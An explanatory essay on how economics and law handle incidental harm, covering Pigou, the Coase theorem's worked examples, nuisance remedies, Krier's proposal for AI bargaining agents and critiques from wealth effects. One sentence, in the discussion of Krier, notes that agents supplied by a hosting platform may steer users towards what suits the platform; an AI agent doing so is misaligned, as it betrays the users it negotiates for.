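# Property rights, bargaining and incidental harm to those who cannot pay

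## How economics and law treat harm done as a by-product

Incidental harm is damage that someone does as a by-product of pursuing something else. For example, a mill owner burns coal to spin cotton, and the smoke blackens the neighbours' washing. The owner gains nothing from the damage, since the mill would earn just as much if the wind carried the smoke out to sea. A thief who steals the washing does a different kind of harm, because taking the clothes is the thief's purpose.

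The neighbour loses a shirt whether someone takes it or smoke from the mill ruins it, but the remedies differ. Someone who wants a thing can make its owner an offer. The mill owner wants nothing the neighbours have, so he has no reason to talk to them unless somebody gives him one. Economists call the smoke an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone who is not party to the activity causing it. A government could tax the smoke, or a court could order the owner to stop or to pay damages. The neighbours might also bargain with him, if they hold a clear right or have enough money. A disagreement between two economists about the tax led to the question of whether bargaining is enough, and for whom.

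### Pigou's tax

In *The Economics of Welfare*, first published in 1920, Arthur Pigou described a person A who does a paid service for B and incidentally harms other people, who cannot in practice make A compensate them. A landowner preserves game, for example, and the rabbits overrun the neighbouring farm, or someone builds a factory in a residential quarter and spoils the sites around it. Pigou also listed the harms from chimney smoke, which damages buildings and vegetables and makes people spend more on laundry and lighting. In all these cases the investor considers only his own return (Pigou's "private net product"), while the country gets that return less the damage (the "social net product"). When the private product exceeds the social product, self-interest carries the activity further than it should go.

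Pigou wanted the state to close the gap by taxing activities that do damage they aren't charged for and paying bounties to those that do good they aren't paid for. He wrote that for each such industry there would be "one rate of tax, which would have the optimum effect" (quoted in Deryugina, Moore and Tol, 2021, *Environmental applications of the Coase Theorem*). In the standard version, that rate equals the marginal damage, which is the harm done by one more unit of the activity.

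Ronald Coase (1960), Pigou's best-known critic, gave the clearest arithmetic for this reasoning in *The Problem of Social Cost* before attacking it. A railway's engines throw sparks into the fields beside the line. One train a day provides services worth $150 a year, costs $50 to run and burns $60 of crops. A second daily train adds services worth only $100, costs another $50 and burns another $60 of crops. If the railway pays nothing for the crops, it gains $50 by running the second train, while the country as a whole loses $10. A tax of $60 on each train makes the second unprofitable, so the railway stops running it, but the first still earns $40 after tax. The tax works even if the railway does not care about the farmers or ever meet them, and even if the farmers receive nothing. The first train still burns their crops, and the Treasury keeps the $60 unless the government chooses otherwise.

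Pigou would not have applied the tax to losses caused by lower prices. When a railway takes a canal's traffic by carrying goods more cheaply, the canal's owners lose money. Some writers wanted the railway to answer for that loss, which Pigou thought a fallacy. He argued that customers gain whatever the old producers lose through lower prices, so the country has no overall loss for a tax to correct. Economists now call a loss caused by changed prices rather than physical damage a pecuniary externality. Pigou's reasoning is sound for the country as a whole, but the canal owner still bears the loss and may be just as ruined as a farmer whose field has burnt.

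### The cattle and the crops

Coase set out to show that the tax might be unnecessary and might even fall on the wrong party. In his main example, a farmer and a cattle-raiser occupy neighbouring land with no fence between them. The cattle stray and eat or trample the crop, which sells at $1 a ton. Fencing the farmer's land would cost $9 a year.

| Steers in the herd | Crops lost in a year | Loss added by the last steer |
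|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 ton ($1) | $1 |
| 2 | 3 tons ($3) | $2 |
| 3 | 6 tons ($6) | $3 |
| 4 | 10 tons ($10) | $4 |

In the first case, the law makes the cattle-raiser liable for the damage. Going from two steers to three raises his compensation bill from $3 to $6, so the third steer costs him $3 on top of its feed and keep. If it brings in $4 more than its feed and keep, he buys it, pays the farmer and is $1 ahead. If it brings in only $2 more, he keeps just two steers. With four steers the bill would reach $10, and he would do better to put up the fence.

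If the law instead lets the cattle wander and gives the farmer no claim, he loses $6 a year with three steers next door. He would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut to two, up to $5 to have it cut to one and up to $6 to be rid of it. A cattle-raiser who keeps the third steer therefore turns down $3, which costs him as much as paying $3 in damages. The steer again has to earn more than $3 to be worth keeping. He would keep it if it earned $4 and give it up if it earned $2, so the herd is the same size under both laws.

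Coase addressed the worry that the starting herd of three was arbitrary. If the farmer instead feared a herd of four, he would pay at most $9 to be rid of the cattle, because he could fence for that amount. He would pay up to $3 for a reduction to three steers and up to $6 for a reduction to two, so the step from three to two is still worth $3 to him. Coase granted that a cattle-raiser might threaten a bigger herd than he really wanted in order to collect more, but set such manoeuvres aside as preliminaries that leave the long-run herd unchanged. That is true of the herd, but it passes rather quickly over the loss to a farmer who has to pay off the threat.

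The law does change who ends up with the money. Suppose the third steer is worth $2 to the cattle-raiser, so that the parties settle on two steers either way. If the cattle-raiser is liable, he pays $3 for the crops the two steers eat, and the farmer loses nothing. If he is not liable, the farmer bears that $3 loss and also pays between $2 and $3 to keep the third steer away, which leaves the farmer between $5 and $6 worse off.

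Coase's example also shows that owning something does not guarantee its preservation, even when others are liable for damaging it. He imagined a tract that yields a crop worth $12 and costs $10 to cultivate, leaving the farmer $2. The cattle-raiser is liable for the $3 of damage his herd does there each year. He would rather pay the farmer anything under $3 to leave the tract bare, and the farmer would accept anything over $2. They make a deal that leaves both better off, and no crop is grown. Liability has still served its purpose, which is to protect the farmer's income.

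### The theorem and its conditions

Coase concluded from examples like this that, if the market works without cost, the final use of resources does not depend on which side the law favours. The law must still favour one side, because until the parties know whether the cattle-raiser is liable, neither has a clear right that it can sell to the other.

Coase did not present any of this as a theorem; George Stigler, an economist at Chicago, named it the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Medema (2024), in *What Happened on Blackstone Avenue?*, points out that economists still have not agreed on one statement of it. Medema and Zerbe (1998), in *The Coase Theorem*, sort the competing versions by their claims. All versions include an efficiency claim, that bargaining, whoever holds the right at the start, leads to an outcome where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse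 off. The stronger versions add an invariance claim, that the outcome is also the same whoever starts with the right. The equal herds in the cattle example illustrate both claims.

The initial entitlement is the right as the law assigns it before any bargaining. Deryugina and colleagues list the conditions under which it does not matter. There must be no wealth effects, meaning that a party's wealth must not change how much it would pay to be rid of the harm or accept to put up with it. Each side must know what every outcome is worth to the other. Both must act rationally, and neither may value a right more highly just because it already holds it. Bargaining must cost nothing, and the courts must enforce whatever the parties agree.

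Some of these conditions matter more than others. Without the one about wealth, the efficiency claim can survive but the invariance claim fails, because a richer or poorer farmer may strike a different bargain that is also efficient. Transaction costs, the costs of finding the other parties, negotiating with them and enforcing the deal, can undermine both claims. Medema reproduces some figures that Coase used in 1959 for a doctor whose work suffers from the noise of a confectioner's machinery. Moving would cost the doctor $200, and stopping the machinery would cost the confectioner $100. If bargaining costs nothing, the machinery stops whoever wins in court, because a confectioner who wins would sell his right for a sum between the two. But the total gain from that sale is only $100. If lawyers and letters cost $150, a confectioner who wins keeps his machinery running and the doctor moves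 out, even though stopping the machinery would be cheaper. If the doctor wins, the machinery stops, so the outcome now depends on the ruling.

Coase himself called the assumption of costless dealing "very unrealistic" and spent most of the article on what follows without it. In 1991 he summed up his lesson as "let us study the world of positive transaction costs" (quoted in Deryugina and colleagues). His followers did not always take the advice. As the lawyers Guido Calabresi and Melamed observed in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972), the theorem, read strictly, is close to true by definition, because people will make every beneficial deal if nothing prevents them. The theorem is useful for its list of things that might prevent such deals.

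### Who harms whom

Coase's second objection to Pigou does not depend on costless bargaining. He argued that the problem is reciprocal, because restraining A to protect B harms A. The usual description, that A harms B and should be restrained, leaves this out. In the confectioner example, which was a real case, the machinery had troubled no one in the doctor's house until the doctor, eight years after moving in, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The disturbance required both the machinery and the consulting room, just as crop damage requires both cattle and crops. Coase wrote that "both parties cause the damage", and that the sensible aim is to avoid the more serious harm, whichever side that means restraining.

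He thought Pigou had partly recognised this without realising it. Pigou listed preventing chimney smoke among his cases of unpaid service, because a factory owner who does so benefits the town and nobody pays him for it. That would suggest subsidising owners who prevent smoke, whereas most later economists wanted to tax those who produce it.

The railway example shows why the direction might matter. If the railway must compensate the farmers, a farmer beside the line receives the market price for his crop whether he sells it or the engine burns it. He has no reason to keep his crop away from the sparks, and farmers will cultivate land along the line that they would otherwise have left alone. Coase supposed that the damage would double as a result, to $120 a train. The first train would then earn $150 but cost $50 to run and $120 in compensation, so the railway would close. On his figures,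 the country would be $20 a year better off with an exempt railway running both trains. He chose those figures to produce that result, and said that different figures would reverse it.

The argument is an objection to paying victims in full for whatever they lose. It is a weaker objection to Pigou's tax than Coase's tone suggests, because the money need not go to the farmers, who then keep every reason to plant elsewhere. According to Deryugina and colleagues, William Baumol showed in 1972 that a Pigovian tax can bring a competitive economy to an efficient result without compensating victims for each additional bit of damage.

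Coase's point that harm is reciprocal is hard to fault as a description of the losses, since whichever side gives way does lose something. But it leaves open which side ought to give way. Coase's answer is the side that would lose less in money terms, which works only when both sides' losses are counted.

### Nuisance, injunctions and damages

Courts were deciding such disputes centuries before economists studied them, mostly as cases of private nuisance. The majority in the UK Supreme Court's *Fearn & others v Board of Trustees of the Tate Gallery* (2023) defined a nuisance as a use of land that wrongfully interferes with the ordinary use and enjoyment of neighbouring land. The interference must be substantial by an ordinary person's standards, and a defendant who is only making common and ordinary use of its own land, given the character of the area, is not liable. The American definition,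 which Open Casebook's *Nuisance* takes from a standard restatement of the law, similarly concerns an invasion, short of trespass, of someone's interest in the use and enjoyment of land. Both definitions protect people through their connection with a piece of land, so a passer-by who inhaled smoke would need some other kind of claim.

Judges have not fully adopted Coase's symmetry. In the Tate case, visitors to a museum's viewing platform could see straight into the glass-walled flats opposite, and the trial judge thought the residents might reasonably put up blinds. Three of the five UK Supreme Court justices held that this wrongly made the victims responsible for avoiding the harm. They also held that a public benefit does not excuse a nuisance, though it may affect the remedy. The two dissenters would have looked for reciprocity and compromise. Older American authority, which Coase quotes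 with approval, is closer to his view. Under it, courts weigh the usefulness of the conduct against the harm in deciding whether there is a nuisance at all.

A court that finds for the neighbour has two main remedies. It can grant an injunction, which orders the activity to stop, or award damages, a sum of money, and let the activity go on. Calabresi and Melamed saw that this choice matters about as much as who wins. When the law protects a right with a property rule, anyone who wants the right must buy it at a price its holder accepts, and the holder may refuse. An injunction works this way, because the factory can reopen only by persuading the neighbour to waive it. When the law protects a right with a liability rule, anyone may take or damage the thing if they pay compensation that a court sets, even if the holder would have asked for more. Either side may hold the right, under either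 rule, so there are four possibilities.

| | Property rule: the holder sets the price | Liability rule: a court sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbour has a right to clean air | The factory must stop unless the neighbour agrees to sell | The factory may go on if it pays damages |
| The factory has a right to pollute | The neighbour must buy the factory off at the factory's price | The neighbour may stop the smoke by compensating the factory |

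Legal writers before Calabresi and Melamed had overlooked the combination at the bottom right, which courts find hard to administer. (They also described inalienable rights, which the holder may not sell at all. Freedom from slavery is their plainest case.)

Calabresi and Melamed use transaction costs to explain why the law does not always protect owners with a property rule, even though such a rule seems better for any owner. They imagined a tract called Guidacres with 1,000 owners, each of whom values his parcel at $8,000. The 100,000 people of the nearby town would each give $100 to have a park there. The land is worth $8 million to its owners and the park $10 million to the town, so a sale would benefit everybody. But each owner knows that the park needs his parcel and can hold out for a larger share of the $2 million surplus. If enough owners demand more than $10,000, the total price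 passes $10 million and there is no park. Any buyer, meanwhile, can claim not to care about parks and hope that the others will pay. A public authority can avoid both problems by setting the price for both sides.

If 10,000 neighbours win an injunction against a polluting factory, the injunction will probably stand even where the factory could have paid them all generously and still come out ahead, because some of them will hold out for more. If the factory has the right to pollute instead, the neighbours will fail to raise the money to buy it off, even where the smoke costs them more than it saves the factory. Calabresi and Melamed argue that when a court cannot tell which side could avoid the harm more cheaply, it tends to award damages, which at least test whether the factory can afford to pay for the harm it does.

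A liability rule can undercompensate an owner who truly values his property above its market price. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a man who says his land is worth $12,000 to him when identical plots have sold for $10,000. He may be holding out for more money, or he may love the place, and a court has no good way of telling which. It will usually award him the market price. The rule therefore protects an owner only up to what an outsider thinks his loss is worth, and only if he can get to court and prove the loss.

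The same framework explains why a thief may not keep stolen shirts by paying for them, even though a polluter may carry on by paying damages. Calabresi and Melamed argue that the thief knew what he wanted and who owned it, and could have made an offer. If he could pay afterwards instead, any thief could override an owner's refusal to sell and take the goods at a price set by a court. The law therefore punishes him by more than the value of the shirts. A careless driver or a factory often cannot bargain in advance with everyone at risk, so the law is readier to accept payment afterwards. Where a polluter could easily have negotiated with its victims, Calabresi and Melamed see no efficiency reason to treat it more gently than the thief.

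All these rules depend on a state to enforce them. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a small man with a cabbage patch and a big man who wants a cabbage. Unless somebody intervenes, the big man gets it, no matter who legally owns the patch.

### The fish in the stream

One of Coase's examples of reciprocal harm, borrowed from Stigler, is a factory that contaminates a stream and kills the fish. Coase wrote that the question is whether the fish are worth more or less than the product that the contamination makes possible.

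Coase values the fish by what people would pay to eat them or to spend a day trying to catch them. If an angling club owns the fishing rights, the factory must consider what the club would accept to allow the pollution. If the factory has the right to pollute, it must consider what the club would offer it to stop. The club's losses count in both cases. Coase's method has no place for a fish's own interest in staying alive, so he left that interest out without judging it to be small.

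People can be in the same position as the fish. The third steer cost its owner $3 under both laws because the farmer could either claim that sum in damages or offer it to have the steer removed. Even a farmer with no money could have promised a share of the crops that the bargain saved. Suppose instead that the cattle trample wild greens gathered by a family who do not own the land, eat what they pick and have nothing to sell. The family cannot sue, so the cattle-raiser pays nothing for the third steer's damage. They cannot pay him to remove it either, so he forgoes no payment by keeping it. The animal costs him only its feed and keep. Even with costless bargaining, perfect information and honest courts, the herd grows as though the family were not there. By the theorem's own standard the result is efficient, because the family have nothing to offer that would make the cattle-raiser better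 off with fewer steers.

Property rights and bargaining make a strong party take into account the harm it does when the victim has either a right that others must buy or the money to buy theirs. This leaves open what happens to a victim who has neither.

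## First view: clear titles make the strong pay for the damage they do

If the family who gathered wild greens had owned the ground, the cattle-raiser would have had to pay for what his third steer ate. One school of thought extends this point, arguing that if weak parties have titles to the things they depend on, and courts enforce those titles, even a very strong neighbour will pay for its damage or avoid causing it. This doesn't require goodwill, because even a company worth a trillion dollars would rather pay $20 than $30.

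### The $5 field

Suppose a firm can gain $1,000 from a project that would ruin a field worth $5 to its owner. For an extra $20, the firm could run the project without harming the field.

If the owner has no title, the firm ruins the field and saves $20. The owner would offer the firm at most $5 to be careful, but the firm would want at least $20.

Under a liability rule, the owner can sue, and the court awards $5. The firm would rather pay $5 than $20, so it still ruins the field, but the owner now gets compensation.

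Under a property rule, the firm needs the owner's permission. The owner will accept anything above $5. The firm will pay anything below $20, because above that it is cheaper to work around the field. If they settle on $12, the owner loses the field but ends up $7 better off than if the firm had never come.

| Owner's protection | Owner's minimum price | What the firm does | What the owner ends up with |
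|---|---|---|---|
| No title | $5 | Ruins the field | Nothing |
| Liability rule | $5 | Ruins the field | $5 |
| Property rule | $5 | Ruins the field | Between $5 and $20 |
| Property rule | $30 | Spends $20 to spare the field | The field |

So a title gets the owner paid, but it saves the field only if the owner's minimum price exceeds $20. Even then, the title may need to be protected by a property rule, because a court setting damages would probably award $5 to an owner who wants $30 for a field like others that sell for $5.

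The firm will pay at most $20 for permission, because that is what its cheapest alternative costs, even though the project is worth $1,000 to it. This disappoints an owner who hoped for a share of the $1,000, but it helps one who wants to be left alone, because asking $21 is enough to make the firm go around. If there were no way around the field, the firm would pay up to $1,000 for it, and only an owner who wanted more than that would keep it.

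Defenders of titles can reply that losing a $5 field for $12 is no tragedy, and that people who depend on their land will ask far more than $20 for it. This is a good reply for an owner who can afford to refuse. Owners are also more likely to be protected when a project threatens several of them. If it would ruin five such fields and the same $20 precaution would protect them all, the firm faces claims of at least $25 and takes the precaution, but only if all five owners press their claims.

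### The chance of having to pay

Under a liability rule, a firm avoids doing harm only if the damages, multiplied by the chance of being held liable, exceed the cost of avoidance. Suppose a firm could spend $20 to avoid ruining a field. A court would award the owner $30, but the owner has only an even chance of winning. The firm expects to pay $15 in damages, which is less than $20, so it ruins the field.

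The Harvard economist Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the standard correction: set the award at the harm divided by the chance of liability. An award of $60 at even odds costs the firm $30 on average, the true value of the field, so it spends the $20. On this reasoning, a firm should pay more than the harm it did if it dumps toxic waste at night, but not if it does the same harm in plain sight.

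Shavell notes that injurers escape liability because victims can't trace the source of the harm or because suing costs too much. If a lawsuit costs $500, a small owner won't bring one over a $5 field, so the firm can ignore the title.

### Anglers against polluters

British anglers found a way round the cost of suing. Their case is often cited by free-market environmentalists, who would rather extend private ownership over rivers, forests and wildlife than have officials regulate their use. The political economist Mark Pennington sets out the argument in a chapter of Veljanovski's *Forever Contemporary* (2015), a collection on Coase. An official in charge of a public river neither gains nor loses from its condition, and well-organised lobbies will press him to favour them. An owner who can charge for fishing has a reason to keep the water clean and to take action against anyone who pollutes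 it.

Private fishing rights are common on British rivers. Riverbank owners charge angling clubs for access, and some clubs have bought stretches of river. Pennington reports that trout and salmon fishing was limited to a small elite in the 1950s but was available in and around most British towns by the early 1990s, and that the water had become much cleaner. In many American states, where the law has often forbidden private ownership of water rights, he finds periodic overfishing and poorer water quality.

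The anglers enforced their rights by pooling money. John Eastwood, a barrister, founded Fish Legal in 1948 as the Anglers' Cooperative Association, according to Fish Legal's *History Timeline*. It fought its first case with a guarantee fund of £200, on behalf of an angling club whose lake a paper mill had polluted with sulphuric acid, and the mill settled. Members' subscriptions and a fund built from donations and legacies now cover the cost of suing. Fish Legal can also pay the other side's costs if a case fails, and the member receives the damages if it succeeds. A small club can therefore credibly threaten to sue a large company.

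This is evidence that owners of modest means can hold powerful polluters to account. It is weaker evidence that ownership cleaned the rivers, because Britain also regulated river pollution by statute in those decades. The damages are also small. Fish Legal counts a little over £2 million in compensation over 15 years, or about £130,000 a year from all polluters together, which a large company could treat as a running cost. Injunctions probably did more. One club won them against an electricity company and the operator of a sewage works, neither of which could then simply pay to keep polluting. However, *The Public Versus the Polluters* (Long, 2026) discusses the limits of nuisance law in dealing with pollution sources that change over time.

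Pennington does not think ownership can solve everything. He thinks ownership is easiest to arrange for things people can fence or guard, such as forests, oyster beds and rivers. Where many people share a resource, he would have them pool their rights in an association that sets rules for its members. He sees no private solution to climate change, and he doubts that a global authority would do better than leaving countries to adapt.

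### Krier's bargaining agents

The anglers needed a barrister, a membership drive and years of fundraising. Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI could make such organising nearly free. His *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* starts from the claim that governments regulate pollution and noise mainly because transaction costs keep millions of people from making their own deals. AI agents could make those deals for them in seconds.

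In his scheme, everyone has a personal agent, a program that learns their preferences and circumstances and negotiates on their behalf. The agent of a parent whose child has asthma might tell approaching delivery trucks that diesel fumes on this street carry a high price. A truck's agent compares this "clean air fee" with the cost of another route and picks the cheaper. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach the hospital, the agents along the way drop their prices to zero. An automatic escrow holds the money, so collecting a small fee does not require a lawsuit.

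The truck driver faces the same choice as the firm beside the field. The driver will go through if the detour costs more than the parent's fee, so the child breathes clean air only if the parent sets the fee high enough.

A factory affects too many people for each to make a separate deal, so their agents would bargain as a bloc. Krier imagines 10,000 residents of a poor district whose agents learn that a factory plans to increase its emissions and immediately name a single price for accepting the smoke. He observes that a multinational is more likely to put a polluting plant in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, and thinks such blocs would counterbalance concentrated wealth.

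Any scheme that requires everyone's consent encourages hold-outs, who could have stopped the park at Guidacres. Krier's first remedy is a bargaining club. When a developer wants to put up an ugly building, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment he would accept, and software turns the entries into one take-it-or-leave-it offer to the developer. Every homeowner receives the same price, so one who overstates his figure risks losing the deal and, Krier says, gains nothing if it goes through. But he gains nothing only if his own figure does not set the price. Suppose three neighbours would accept $100,000, $200,000 and $300,000, and the common price is the highest figure entered. The third can enter $350,000 and, if the developer still agrees, collect an extra $50,000. A fixed offer from the developer, which the club could only accept or refuse, would remove the incentive to overstate.

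His other remedies make refusal expensive. Owners who habitually name extreme prices would lose voting weight or pay a regular fee in proportion to the price they claim. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, someone who says a home is worth $10 million would pay $100,000 a year. A group that blocks a project would also have to reimburse everyone else for their losses, such as the lower rents that new housing would have brought.

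These charges would expose people who are bluffing, but they would also fall on sincere owners who have little cash. Under an ordinary property rule, the owner who wanted $30 for the field could refuse a lower offer without paying anything. If she must pay each year to keep her price at $30, she may have to lower it, and once it drops below $20 she loses the field. Krier designed the fee with wealthy opponents of new housing in mind, but it weakens the feature of a title that lets a poor owner keep what she has.

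To help poor people bargain, Krier proposes that governments or charities fund a basic agent for anyone who cannot afford one, much as they fund public defenders. The support could come as vouchers, like Swedish school vouchers, or as an allowance of computing power to use as they choose. He would also settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by giving each person an equal vote whatever their wealth.

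He expects agents to become so cheap that the rich will gain little by paying for better ones, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, are less sure. If an agent bargains better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes, though they expect the advantage to tail off. They also distinguish agents that users bring with them from those provided by the platform hosting the deal, which may steer users towards whatever suits the platform. When an action becomes nearly free, people do too much of it. Employers already face floods of AI-written job applications, and a factory might face as many automated claims. Shahidi and colleagues accept that agents will cut transaction costs sharply, but leave open whether people will be better off overall.

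Krier's proposal still needs a state, because courts must make the delivery company pay if it refuses, and the law must define property, enforce contracts and punish crime. He calls this role "framework guarantor", as opposed to central planner.

### What Krier concedes

Krier accepts that no agent can settle the initial entitlement. He would start from the rights that courts have built up over centuries and leave changes to democratic politics. He also accepts that the initial entitlement affects more than who gets paid, because of wealth effects. A poor farmer may sell a rich factory the right to pollute for very little because he needs cash.

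This concession matters more than the essay suggests. In Krier's examples the weaker side already has a right it can sell. His developer must satisfy every homeowner, and his billionaire who wants a public beach for a party must make an offer to everyone who would lose access. The 10,000 residents can set a price for the smoke only if they have the right to stop it. If they lack that right, the factory can ignore them, however well organised they are, unless they have enough money to pay it to stop. Providing them with a skilled negotiator at public expense does not give them that right.

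Krier also grants that rulers cannot reliably commit to honouring a bargain later, a difficulty known as the political Coase theorem. He hopes public prices and automated audits would at least make it harder for them to cheat.

Finally, Krier concedes that the state must outright prohibit a "recipe for ruin", such as releasing a deadly pathogen. Bargaining can put a price on diesel fumes or a blocked view, but someone who plans to release a pathogen isn't looking for a deal, and no price would make it acceptable to let one person threaten civilisation.

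### Injurers who cannot pay

Krier's examples of catastrophe mostly involve deliberate harm, but incidental harm can also be too large for a price to control. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell studied injurers whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because it loses everything either way. In the deterrence condition, damages therefore equal the smaller of the court's award and the injurer's assets.

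Suppose a small chemical works has a 10 per cent chance of a spill that would do $100,000 of damage, and a $1,000 valve would cut the chance to 8 per cent. The valve is worth buying because it prevents $2,000 of expected harm. But a works with assets of $30,000 can lose no more than that. The valve saves it only 2 per cent of $30,000, or $600, so the works does not buy it, even if the neighbours have perfect titles and excellent lawyers.

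Limited assets also encourage firms to take up dangerous activities they would otherwise avoid. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage. The utility has little reason to insure voluntarily, since much of the premium would cover losses it would never have to pay.

Governments can make insurance compulsory, which works well if insurers can check a firm's precautions and charge accordingly. If they can't, the firm may take even less care than before, because its own money is now safe. Governments can also demand minimum assets, make parent companies liable, regulate safety directly or threaten managers with prison. Shavell finds drawbacks in each. A minimum-asset rule, for instance, would exclude a firm that could pay its expected harm (the damage an accident would do, multiplied by the chance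 of one) but not the full bill if an accident happened. He concludes in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge of the risks and injurers may escape suit or run out of money.

A rich neighbour is in this respect safer for the owner of a field than a poor one, because it can pay whatever a court awards. Titles deter a powerful actor best when the harm is easy to trace and small relative to its wealth, and much less when the harm could exceed everything it owns.

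### A harm that runs between firms

Sometimes the people who bargain are not the ones who bear the remaining loss. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) build a model in which firms replace workers with AI and the laid-off workers then spend less on what all the firms sell. They argue that giving each worker an AI agent to bargain for her would not solve the problem.

Under the model's illustrative parameters, converted to dollars, a worker costs $100 for a task that AI can do for $30, so replacing her saves $70. She recovers 30 per cent of her lost wage elsewhere and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. With ten equal firms, her employer bears $3.50 of that loss and its nine rivals bear $31.50. If installing the AI costs $50, the employer gains $16.50 by going ahead, while the owners of all ten firms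 together lose $15.

If the worker negotiates $20 in severance and spends half of it on the industry's products, the rivals' loss falls from $31.50 to $22.50. The severance also gives her employer less reason to replace her. But if the employer still replaces her, the rivals bear a loss that neither she nor the employer had any reason to consider. In the model, worker bargaining removes this loss only if it fully replaces the worker's income.

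The rivals could bargain with one another instead. According to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, all of them would have to join the agreement, since any group smaller than the whole industry ignores the harm it does to outsiders. Each member would gain by promising restraint and then automating anyway, and its rivals could not observe how much it had automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that the obstacle is each firm's incentive to cheat, which cheaper negotiation would not remove.

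That conclusion is a little too strong as a reply to Krier, whose scheme includes contracts that courts enforce. If firms could verify one another's automation, a binding agreement would stop members from cheating, although each firm would still prefer to stay outside and let the others limit their automation. The model may also overstate the loss. Rivals lose through lower prices, so the loss is a pecuniary externality, and Pigou would have set the buyers' gain against it. The model counts money incomes and leaves that gain out.

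The objection is still right that the case for titles has a gap. A firm has no title to its customers' spending, so it cannot sue a rival whose layoffs reduce that spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss that falls on other firms, which in this example is $31.50. A government could collect the tax without agreement among the firms, but it would need to know how many tasks each had automated. It could require firms to report the number and could audit their payrolls, while rival firms have no power to do either.

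## Second view: bargaining protects those who can pay

Critics of Coasean bargaining often agree that two parties who can talk freely will make any deal that leaves both better off, but they object that a party can only offer what it has. A poor victim may be unable to pay a rich polluter to stop, even when the smoke ruins her health and stopping would cost the polluter very little, and economists will still call the outcome efficient.

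### Eighty dollars of smoke

Suppose a factory earns an extra $80 by letting smoke drift over the house next door. The woman who lives there would want at least $100 to put up with it, but she has only $40 to spend.

If she holds the right to clean air, the factory can offer her up to $80 to allow the smoke. She turns it down, so there is no smoke. If the factory holds the right to pollute, it wants at least $80 to stop, but she can offer only $40, so the smoke continues. In both cases, bargaining costs nothing and each side knows exactly what the other wants.

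Both outcomes are efficient, because no change from either one would suit both sides. A court therefore can't use efficiency to decide whom to favour, yet its decision determines whether she breathes smoke.

The smaller her budget, the more the ruling matters. The table below assumes that she would spend everything she has on clean air.

| What the smoke is worth to the factory | She holds the right | The factory holds it and she has $40 | The factory holds it and she has nothing |
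|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | No smoke | No smoke; she pays | Smoke |
| $30 | No smoke | No smoke; she pays | Smoke |
| $80 | No smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| $120 | Smoke; she receives at least $100 | Smoke | Smoke |

With no money and no right, she is as powerless as the family who gathered wild greens. The factory can pollute her air to save a dollar, even if one of Krier's publicly funded agents negotiates for her.

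She could borrow if clean air would earn her money, as it might if she ran a laundry, but few lenders would give her a loan just so she could sleep better.

### Why the two prices differ

The $100 is her willingness to accept and the $40 is her willingness to pay. A wealth effect can make these amounts differ, because a person who holds a valuable right is richer than one who has to buy it. Coase's farmer had no such gap because his crops had a market price. Three dollars' worth of trampled crops cost him $3 whether he paid to save them or accepted money for the loss.

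When the stronger versions of the Coase theorem assume wealth effects away, they exclude victims whose loss is large compared with what they own.

E. J. Mishan, an economist at the London School of Economics, argued in *Pareto Optimality and the Law* (1967) that when the harm is serious, the outcome that looks best can depend on which law is already in force. If the law permits smoke, the victims can't raise enough money to stop it, so an economist who adds up the offers concludes that the smoke should continue. If the law forbids smoke, the factory can't offer enough to satisfy the victims, and the same economist concludes that the air should stay clean. Mishan wanted the law to recognise "amenity rights" to things such as quiet and clean air, so that polluters would have to pay the people they harm for permission to pollute.

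Some economists objected that a business that only just covers its costs has no surplus to pay a polluter to stop. Medema and Zerbe reply that if neither business has a surplus, the pollution drives the victim out at once and "the externality would cease to exist". That answer is tolerable when the victim is a laundry whose staff and machines can move to other work, but it is a poor one when the victim is a village.

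Steven Landsburg, an economist who defends efficiency as a guide to policy, gives an extreme example in *Efficiency* (2010), a post on his blog The Big Questions. Bill Gates is crossing a desert with a bottle of water that he values at $10,000, simply because he is so rich. He meets Fred, who is dying of thirst and has only $100. By the efficiency criterion, Gates should keep the water because he values it at more than Fred can pay. But if Fred snatches the bottle, he won't sell it for less than $50,000, which is more than Gates would pay, so by the same criterion Fred should now keep it. Landsburg concedes that the criterion "flirts with incoherence" here.

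A reader of The Big Questions objected that Fred could offer a lifetime of service for the water. Courts would not enforce that bargain, since freedom from slavery is a right nobody may sell. Such a bargain also would not help someone whose labour was worth nothing to Gates.

Landsburg replies that such cases are rare. He says he can prove that the two prices are nearly equal when the stakes are small compared with a person's income, as they usually are in public policy. If a $10 million guard rail would save one life among a million people, each person weighs $10 against a one-in-a-million chance of death. A person who would pay $15 for that much extra safety would also want about $15 to go without it.

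This is a fair defence of guard rails. But "small compared with income" excludes more and more as income falls. A $40 loss that a surgeon would hardly notice is everything the factory's neighbour has. Money also has to be able to replace the thing lost. The economist Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that the gap widens when a good has no close substitute, which is true of a sound pair of lungs. (Laboratory experimenters find gaps even for coffee mugs, where wealth can hardly be the reason.)

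### Who lives beside the pollution

If harm falls where willingness to pay to avoid it is low, poor people should live with more of it, and in the United States they do. In *Environmental Justice*, Banzhaf, Ma and Timmins review some 35 years of research linking pollution with poverty and race. In North Carolina, large polluters often operate in the richer counties but cluster in the poorer neighbourhoods within them. Studies that find no such pattern mostly compare large areas, which can hide differences between neighbourhoods.

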